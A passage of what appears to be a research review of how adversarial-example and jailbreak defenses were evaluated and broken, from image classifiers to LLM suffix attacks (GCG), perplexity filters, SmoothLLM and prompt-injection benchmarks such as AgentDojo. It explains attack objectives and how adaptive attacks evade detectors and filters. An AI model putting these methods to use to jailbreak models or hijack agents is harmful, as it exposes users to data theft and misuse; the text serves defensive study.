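Some defenses instead use randomness to disrupt the attacker's optimization. One of the ICLR defenses rescales each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it with a random margin. The gradient for one draw shows how to fool the network at that size and position, which will probably not recur. The designers tried an attack over a small fixed set of draws, which left a robust accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible".

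The attacker can respond with expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, with the defender's random draw *r* in place of the camera angle:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Each gradient in the sum combines a direction that works for most draws with one specific to its own draw. The draw-specific parts largely cancel, so with *n* draws their influence falls to about 1/√*n* of its single-draw level, or about a tenth for a hundred draws.

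Robust accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled the model in all ten draws. Against another defense, which switches off units at random, ten draws per step were enough. In the formula for *V*, a defender's random draw is one more condition to average over, and an attacker who knows the draw's distribution can prepare for it.

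### Thirteen defenses that had tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, designers seemed to have taken the advice to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that almost no defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were in 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they picked from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

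| Defense | Re-evaluation | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans pictures with a generative model) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
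| Error-correcting codes (many small classifiers) | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (deliberately dissimilar classifiers) | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends each picture with others) | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The permitted change is the same before and after within each row, but the dataset and the size of that change differ between rows, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defenses.

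The original adaptive tests often failed because designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own. Other designers stopped their attacks too early. The ensemble-diversity paper ran its main attacks for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

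In other papers, the attack used to test the defense optimized the wrong objective. Mixup inference blends each picture with other randomly chosen pictures before classifying it. Its designers tested it by generating several adversarial pictures separately and averaging them, although each came from an attack that had failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimized the attack through the blending step, which reduced robust accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defense.

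The last defense in the table looked so well tested that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. It runs a separate detector for each label. The designers tested it with an attack that raised the score of whichever wrong label's detector was already most confident. This can be ineffective because all the detectors' scores may rise together, leaving the same one highest. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time, raising its detector's score while lowering that of the highest-scoring other detector, and kept the best result.

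One defense, a classifier built on random sampling, was also vulnerable to repeated attempts. It mislabeled some unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting one of those pictures until the classifier mislabeled it.

### One defense from proposal to collapse

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is a defense that deliberately causes gradient masking, which designers usually try to avoid or hide. In a standard network, each unit passes on its value if that value is positive and otherwise passes on zero. k-WTA keeps only the largest values in each layer, a tenth of them in the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested. A tiny change in the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless to an attacker.

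The designers reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained network and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. They tested with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network. Even in favorable cases, such transferred images typically succeed less than half the time, so they could hardly have refuted a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

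Tramèr and colleagues first ran an ordinary attack for 400 steps. The error rose and fell erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial pictures only by luck. They then plotted the model's output along a straight line away from a picture. Even over changes of at most 0.1%, the curve was a series of flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. The gradient at a picture describes only the flat stretch around it, but over a larger distance the jumps might add up to an overall slope.

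At each of 100 steps, they found that slope by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the permitted change. Attackers use the same averaging against randomized defenses, except that here they supplied the randomness themselves. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the other.

The second figure means that k-WTA had ruined the adversarial training it was supposed to improve. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds the model's mistakes, and k-WTA prevented the training attack from finding them, just as it had the testers' attack. ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs them, also weakened adversarial training, but by less. Under the new attack, a network with ME-Net and adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 32%, while the same kind of network with adversarial training alone had over 40%.

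### A checklist and a standard attack

Between the second and third re-evaluations, Carlini and colleagues published their 2019 guidelines with a checklist of common flaws. They ask researchers, among other things, to state a threat model, use adaptive attacks, report accuracy on unaltered pictures, and plot attack success against the size of the permitted change. They call the checklist's items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that following it blindly would probably do harm.

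A checklist that is easy to fill in can still be hard to enforce. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item, but its threat model entry mostly describes the defense, not what the attacker knows or may change. Its adaptive attack entry lists two general-purpose attacks and one made for the model being tested.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), makes some of these choices for designers by running four attacks in sequence with preset settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximizing the usual training error and the other a measure based on the gaps between the model's label scores. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that makes the model switch labels.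 The fourth, Square, changes random square regions of the image and uses no gradients. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack results under a fixed limit on the size of the change.

This dealt with many of the flaws the re-evaluations had found, such as too few steps, badly chosen step sizes and faulty custom code. It also made figures from different papers comparable. For models with adversarial training, the figures have held up well. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built larger sets of attacks and tested them on 13 models they had not used to choose the attacks. Under RobustBench's standard limit on changes to each color value, their largest set was on average 0.2 percentage points weaker than AutoAttack. When they instead limited the overall distance between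 the original and altered images, it was 1.5 points stronger.

AutoAttack is still a static attack in this report's sense, because Croce and Hein chose its algorithms, objectives and settings before most of the defenses existed. It computes new pictures for every model, which makes it much stronger than a list of stock inputs. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been tried on four of the thirteen defenses they studied and had only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It cannot be applied directly to detectors, and its budget is preset. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used at most about 7,600 passes through a model per picture, while the attack on k-WTA took two million evaluations.

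Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no tool can automate adaptive testing, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Nasr and colleagues observe that gradient search, which takes little compute, breaks image defenses far more effectively than any human could. Both can be right, because a person decides what the software searches for. Fixed attacks became common again when researchers began testing language-model defenses in 2023.

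### What a fixed perturbation size hides

A leaderboard also fixes how much an attacker may change an image and how to measure the change. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, against changes of many sizes under several measures. The three measures that matter here are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single color value; the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the two images; and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

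Varying the size of the changes an attacker may make under ℓ2 moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. One CIFAR-10 model leads another by 71.1% to 58.9% at the standard ℓ2 size, but falls behind when the attacker may make larger changes.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Two models can swap ranks over a fraction of a point, and at very small perturbation sizes the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unmodified images. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed order above the standard perturbation size.

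Changing the measure makes a much bigger difference. One of the two CIFAR-10 models tied for first place at the standard ℓ∞ size has 67.8% robust accuracy there but 11.3% at the standard ℓ1 size. The ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker switch a dozen of a picture's 3,072 color values from zero to full brightness, and training against small changes everywhere does little to protect against that. Both figures are correct, but each means little without the kind of change it refers to. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks in their own sets, so their method can miss gradient masking, the same problem that misled designers in 2018.

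### Agents that write the attack

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can replace the person who decides what the software should search for. It uses 51 implementations of published image defenses, along with 24 that Carlini and Alex Kurakin had rewritten as exercises for a self-study course. The agent gets the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and has to return altered versions. The agent breaks a defense if it reduces robust accuracy to less than half the accuracy on the unaltered images.

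The agent must get the defense running, make it differentiable, check that a single gradient step helps, and extend that to a full iterative attack. In the first published version of the benchmark, the best model on real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these four tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, respectively. When gradients were masked, it never found a correct fix. In one case it replaced a troublesome step's gradient with the sum of the picture's pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain.

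The ICML version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. The exercises contain real defenses in tidier code, so much of the difficulty probably lies in the programming, and a defense may survive such an agent just because its code is messy.

All of these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that by March 2026, agents were designing algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

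### What survived

Adversarial training survived because it puts an adaptive attacker inside the training loop. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimize the error under the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\, \epsilon]^N} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

At every training step, the program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the resulting images correctly. The next attack targets the adjusted weights, so the network never trains against an attack made for an older version of itself.

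Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not refute the claims for this method. It kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 and had passed its designers' own checks for gradient masking. The only other defense whose claims held up was a variant that needed less computation. It had claimed only 16% against image changes half as large, and kept 15%. By 2026 the best models tested by Scionis and colleagues had reached 67.8% against changes nearly the same size as those in the 47% result. This is progress, but an attacker limited to barely visible changes can still make these models misclassify about a third of images.

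Even these figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit instead. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the network gives the top label to noisy copies with probability at least *p_A*, and any other label with probability at most *p_B*. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an ℓ2 size below

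$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the formula gives the distance at which the top label could lose its lead in the worst case. If *p_A* is 99%, *p_B* is 1% and σ is 0.25, then *R* is about 0.58. The proof covers every attack within that radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

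Smoothing itself averages over the random draws of noise, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the noise works. The noise-based defenses broken in 2018 relied on the attacker failing to do that averaging.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation, however, because nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly for a large network, so the program has to estimate it from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, that shows with 99.9% confidence only that *p_A* is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per color value on CIFAR-10 would require a radius of 1.74. With σ at 0.25, the limit is about 0.95. With σ at 0.5, the network would have to give the same label to at least 99.975% of copies, under noise so heavy that a small photo is hard to recognize.

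The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. It covers only changes within the radius, and putting a sticker on a stop sign or turning the camera usually changes a picture by much more than that.

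## 2023 and 2024: fixed attack sets for language models

Researchers returned to fixed attacks in 2023 because, according to Nasr and colleagues, they had no automatic attack on text that was effective without heavy computation. They reused known malicious prompts, and often ran general-purpose attack software with little computation and without adapting it to the defense.

### Searching for a suffix

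The attack that set the pattern was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG takes a request *r* that a model would normally refuse and adds a suffix *s* of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its answer with an agreeing phrase *y\**, since a model that starts by agreeing usually carries on:

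$$\min_{s} \; -\log p\big(y^* \mid r, s\big)$$

An attacker targeting an image classifier can shift every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient gives. In a language model, changing a token means replacing it with a different one, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a large jump poorly. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist 256 promising replacements for each of the suffix's 20 tokens. In each round, it draws 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. Producing one suffix takes 500 rounds, or 256,000 runs of the model.

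Before GCG, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) had used gradients to find short strings that misled a model when added to any input, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. GCG made the idea work on chat models with safety training. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. A single suffix could take hours on several graphics processors.

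### The dispute over universal suffixes

Zou's group optimized each suffix over 25 harmful requests and up to four open models at once, to avoid a new search for every request. Expectation over transformation takes the same step with camera angles instead of requests and models. The group then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests and on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

| Target model | Request alone | One suffix, made on four open models | Any of four suffixes |
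|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of four tries at a request works. PaLM 2 also faced more tries than the other models because Zou and colleagues sampled eight of its answers to each prompt. They also noticed a sign of overfitting. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search, then fell as the suffix became more closely tuned to the open models.

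Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They made three new suffixes with each of three sets of source models that Zou's group had used, and measured how much each suffix raised the ASR over the plain request. The suffixes had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and a version of Starling-7B, all of which had been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). Suffixes made for Llama-2-7B did not even transfer reliably to Llama-2-13B.

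Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They stress that their results do not contradict the earlier measurements, but the transfer seen on a few target models did not generalize to all of them. In the later version of their paper, they use a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and call the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

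The two groups also judged success differently. Zou's group searched answers for stock phrases, while Meade's used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared both methods with human experts on 300 examples. Phrase matching agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and labeled 64% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful ones. Zou's success rates are therefore probably too high and Meade's too low. But Llama Guard still caught about four in ten harmful answers, so its errors would not reduce a high success rate to an average of zero.

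### Stored jailbreaks

Testers of image defenses normally have to run an attack, because a change computed for one image seldom works on another. But a universal suffix is a line of text that testers can paste after any request, so a file of old suffixes looks like a reasonable substitute for a search that takes hours.

Researchers had good reason to keep fixed sets of attack prompts. Many papers had withheld their prompts, relied on closed code or attacked commercial models that later changed, so nobody could repeat the experiments. JailbreakBench addressed this with a public repository of prompts from GCG and other attacks, a list of 100 harmful requests, and ready-made versions of five defenses. Within two months of its release, other researchers were reusing the stored prompts.

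Chao and colleagues wrote that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. They left attack code unstandardized because they expected it to differ from one defense to the next. Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 re-evaluation of image defenses, was a co-author. The people who built the collections therefore still knew the lesson from image defenses, but their stored prompts were much easier to use than the advice that came with them.

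### Filters for odd-looking text

GCG suffixes look like gibberish and usually stop working after small changes. A defense could exploit either weakness without making the model any better at refusing harmful requests. Tests with these suffixes had already exaggerated the danger to new models, and they also exaggerated the strength of these defenses.

A perplexity filter exploits the odd look. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarizes how surprising a text of *n* tokens is:

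$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A text with a perplexity of 1,000 is as surprising, on average, as tokens drawn from 1,000 equally likely options. In one measurement, nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in Zou's collection. On five models, at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes passed the filter. A stricter version that checks the text in windows of ten tokens stopped all of them. The first filter also blocked 6% of ordinary instructions and the stricter one 9%, which Jain's group considered too many for a filter that discards whatever it flags.

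Jain's group did try an adaptive attack, adding a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's objective. The search struggled to find suffixes that both had low perplexity and worked as jailbreaks. With a small penalty, nearly all suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With a larger penalty, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. The group concluded that text might differ from images, where an optimizer would quickly have defeated such a filter, and that a defense has some value if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. They added that text optimizers might improve quickly, or might not.

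Their own data gave reason to doubt that the filter would keep working. Halving the suffix to ten tokens raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and its chance of passing the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Since one simple change helped this much, the search had probably not come close to finding the best available attack.

A year later, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reported an adaptive attack that got past a windowed perplexity filter on Llama-2-7B, a model with strong safety training. The attack changes the suffix at random and discards every candidate the filter would catch, so the search doesn't have to balance jailbreaking the model against passing the filter. The filter's threshold let 99.9% of ordinary text through, which made it more lenient than Jain's but about as lenient as a filter for everyday use would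 have to be.

Fluent attacks mostly get past perplexity filters. *PAPILLON* (2024) describes a program that generates jailbreaks in coherent prose, and a perplexity filter lowered their attack success rate by less than ten percentage points in nearly all cases. For *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials.

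Those 100 prompts were a static attack too, since nobody had adapted them to the filter, but that matters less when the attack succeeds.

### SmoothLLM and brittle suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploited the brittleness of GCG suffixes. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1%. The defense makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority label.

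GCG had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies and random character swaps. It also reduced utility, by an amount that depended on the settings. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

SmoothLLM also has a mathematical guarantee, modeled on randomized smoothing. If α is the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, then *N* copies stop the attack with probability

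$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of its suffix change. Their certificate therefore holds only for attacks that meet this assumption, whereas the image certificate holds for every change within its radius.

Voting makes that assumption critical because it amplifies whichever outcome is more common. With ten copies and an α of 80%, the attack gets through only 0.6% of the time. If a sturdier attack survives the character changes 80% of the time (an α of 20%), it gets through the vote 97% of the time, so the defense would be worse than a single altered copy.

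PAIR is an attack in which a second language model writes and revises jailbreaks in ordinary prose. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In the 2026 trials by Pratap and colleagues, character changes raised the success rate of fluent jailbreaks. Voting may be part of the reason. Scrambled text can also weaken a model's refusals. When Jain's group split words into unusual tokens, Vicuna complied with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%.

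Robey's group ran an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so the group optimized suffixes against a differentiable stand-in that changes tokens instead of characters, then transferred them to the real defense. The image re-evaluations had already found that attacking a smooth stand-in instead of the real defense tends to work poorly, so this result was weak evidence that SmoothLLM was robust.

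### Simple attacks adapted to each model

In April 2024, Meade's group called preference-trained models "extremely hard to jailbreak". The same month, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported ASRs of 100% on several such models, including Gemma-7B and both sizes of Llama 2 that Meade's group had tested. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes an attack that adds a suffix to a handwritten prompt. The attack changes a few neighboring tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to start its reply with an agreeing word. It uses the probabilities of the model's first word, without gradients, and takes at most 10,000 steps per run. A suffix that works on an easy request becomes the starting point for harder ones.

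Meade's group corrected an inflated attack result by showing that GCG suffixes transfer badly. But they also treated GCG's failure as a sign of robustness, which produced an inflated defense result.

The clearest case is R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG. In the developers' tests, GCG succeeded only 6% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues did little better with their standard prompt and random search, which succeeded 12% of the time. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by a strange suffix, so they switched to a prompt built around an example of the unwanted behavior. The new prompt had a 90% success rate alone and 100% with random search. It worked less well on Llama 2. The standard prompt never succeeded on GPT-4o, but a version rewritten for that model succeeded 72% of the time, and 100% with random search. Claude models did not provide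 word probabilities, so the researchers used a feature that let customers write the beginning of the model's answer.

These figures come from attacks on 50 requests, sometimes with many restarts. GPT-4 judged the results and gave several false positives for one model, Claude 2.1. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how current ones would perform. The lesson about testing is less dated. No single method worked well on every model, and Andriushchenko's group warned that even a large suite of static attacks can lead to "a significant overestimation of robustness".

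### AgentDojo

Indirect prompt injection needed a different kind of test, because the harm comes from what an agent does with its tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) has four simulated settings: an office with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and a state, such as the contents of an inbox, that changes as the agent acts. Placeholders in the data mark where an attacker's text can go.

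The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks what the agent did and how the state changed, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti's group avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks". Its attack is a replaceable function that receives the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder, so a researcher can write a new attack for every defense.

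The paper still had to supply initial attacks, and it compared four fixed messages on GPT-4o. Three of them succeeded less than 6% of the time, while the fourth, which poses as an important note from the user, succeeded 47.7% of the time. Picking the best of the four for each case added about ten percentage points. The paper then used the important-message attack for all its main comparisons between models and between defenses.

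That attack also has fixed conditions, some of which favor the attacker. The benchmark places the injected text where the agent will read it during the task, and the message addresses the user and the model by name. Using the correct names raised the ASR by only about two points over a message without names, but getting either name wrong cut it by roughly half. Position also mattered, and injections near the end of a tool's output succeeded up to 70% of the time.

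The paper's own results made the important-message attack the natural standard. Anyone with a new defense could run all 629 cases on GPT-4o for about $35 and compare the result with published figures. Writing a new attack takes skill, makes the results harder to compare, and gives the defense's designer a worse score. Benchmarks with new attacks written for each defense did not appear until 2026.

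One of the first defenses tested on AgentDojo repeats the user's request after every tool call. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 27.8%, but Debenedetti's group predicted that it would probably not withstand adaptive attacks. In 2025, Nasr's group tested this kind of defense and measured ASRs as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks and above 95% with an adaptive attack.

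## 2025: adaptive attackers defeat published language-model defenses

### New attacks on AgentDojo

In January 2025 a government team at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote new attacks for the system it was testing, as AgentDojo's designers had hoped testers would. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent running the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. This model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

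The institute's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

Because the tasks were held out, the team needed a single attack that did well on average across tasks, as in the formula for *V*, rather than one tuned to a known request. Both measurements used the same model, so the gap of 70 percentage points shows how outdated the existing attacks were against it.

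The team also varied the number of attempts. For five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average ASR was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If *p_c* is the chance of success per attempt in case *c*, and attempts are independent, then the ASR after *k* attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,1 - (1 - p_c)^k\,\big]$$

If every case had the same 57% chance of success, all 25 attempts would fail on fewer than one case in a billion. An ASR of 80% means that all 25 failed on about a fifth of the cases, so the chance must vary widely between cases, and repetition helps an attacker most on those where the attack already works occasionally.

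CAISI also warned that an average success rate across attack goals can hide the most serious ones. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy and dangerous, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a stray email. CAISI had added several such goals to AgentDojo and released its version as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

### Eight defenses against optimized strings

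A month later, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argued that weak evaluations had slowed progress even on the "toy" problem of small image changes, and that the move to language models had made things worse. In March, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang et al., 2025) tested eight defenses proposed for agents or adaptable to them. Three were detectors, including a perplexity filter. Three changed the agent's prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after each tool result. Of the last two, one paraphrased incoming text and the other fine-tuned the model on examples of resisted attacks.

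The researchers used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which planted text tries to make an agent harm its user or steal the user's data. They ran all eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of them on one built on Llama3-8B. Their main attack was GCG, the gradient-guided search for suffixes, with a new objective. To get past a detector, the search minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$$

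The first term is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and the second is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of two-part objective against image detectors in 2017. Breaking the paraphrasing defense required two strings, one to hijack the agent and one to make the paraphraser copy the first unchanged.

Without any defense, InjecAgent's plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The best defense cut the Vicuna rate to 12%. The adaptive attacks all succeeded more than 50% of the time. A fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

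Some of that increase came from adding an optimized string, which the plain injections lacked, rather than from adapting the string to the defenses. For two of the defenses, Zhan and colleagues also tested strings optimized against the undefended agent, which isolates the effect of adaptation.

| Defense | Agent | ASR, string made for the undefended agent | ASR, string adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
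| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Adapting the attack to the defense made a large difference in three of the four rows. On the Vicuna agent, paraphrasing already failed more than half the time against an attack string that was not designed to evade it.

Zhan's group also had an advantage that the government team chose not to use. It optimized each string for one test case, including the user's request, and had the weights of both the agent and the defense. The reported success rates are therefore averages over strings tailored to each case. They show that each defense can fail badly, but not how often it would fail against an attacker who plants one message without knowing what users will request. The group attacked each defense only on its own and did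 not measure how much the defenses interfered with ordinary work.

### Defenses tested with one injected instruction

Some tests had fixed the attacker's goal as well as the attack. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Their developers had measured success mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a short fixed phrase. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced that instruction with a range of tasks in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, and both defenses looked much weaker.

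Jia's group drew the injected tasks from two benchmarks. One covers seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, and the other consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Some of these tasks have graded scores, so the group reports an attack success value, the model's average score on the injected task. Where an answer is either right or wrong, this value equals the ASR.

| Defense | Developers' result with GCG | Varied tasks, ordinary GCG | Varied tasks, adapted GCG |
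|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

The paired figures are for the language tasks and the exam questions. Both defenses mark the boundary between instructions and data with special tokens and delete those tokens from incoming data. To get past this filter, Jia's group adapted the attack to use the ordinary tokens whose internal representations were closest to those of the special ones.

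For StruQ, most of the change appeared when the injected task varied, before any adaptation. The comparison with the developers' figures is rough because the two tests may have differed in other ways. To save computation, Jia's group also ran GCG on only 50 language cases and 25 exam cases, but these gaps are too wide for a few cases to explain.

Adapting an attack doesn't necessarily make it strong. The group also used a handwritten attack that combines several known tricks. It scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against the two defenses, and an adapted version scored between 0.04 and 0.16. A tester who tried only the adapted version could truthfully have reported that both defenses withstood an adaptive attack.

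The defenses also reduced utility more than their developers had reported. The undefended model scored 0.65 on the language tasks and 0.45 on the exam questions. StruQ lowered these scores to 0.54 and 0.35, and SecAlign to 0.48 and 0.34. The developers missed this because they compared each defended and undefended model with a third, older model and found similar win rates. In a direct comparison, an AI judge preferred StruQ's answers to the undefended model's only 22% of the time, and SecAlign's 36% of the time.

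Jia and colleagues then tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. The handwritten attack alone scored 0.68 and 0.75. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 when users asked it to do the same kinds of task, so it carried out an attacker's tasks about as well as its users'.

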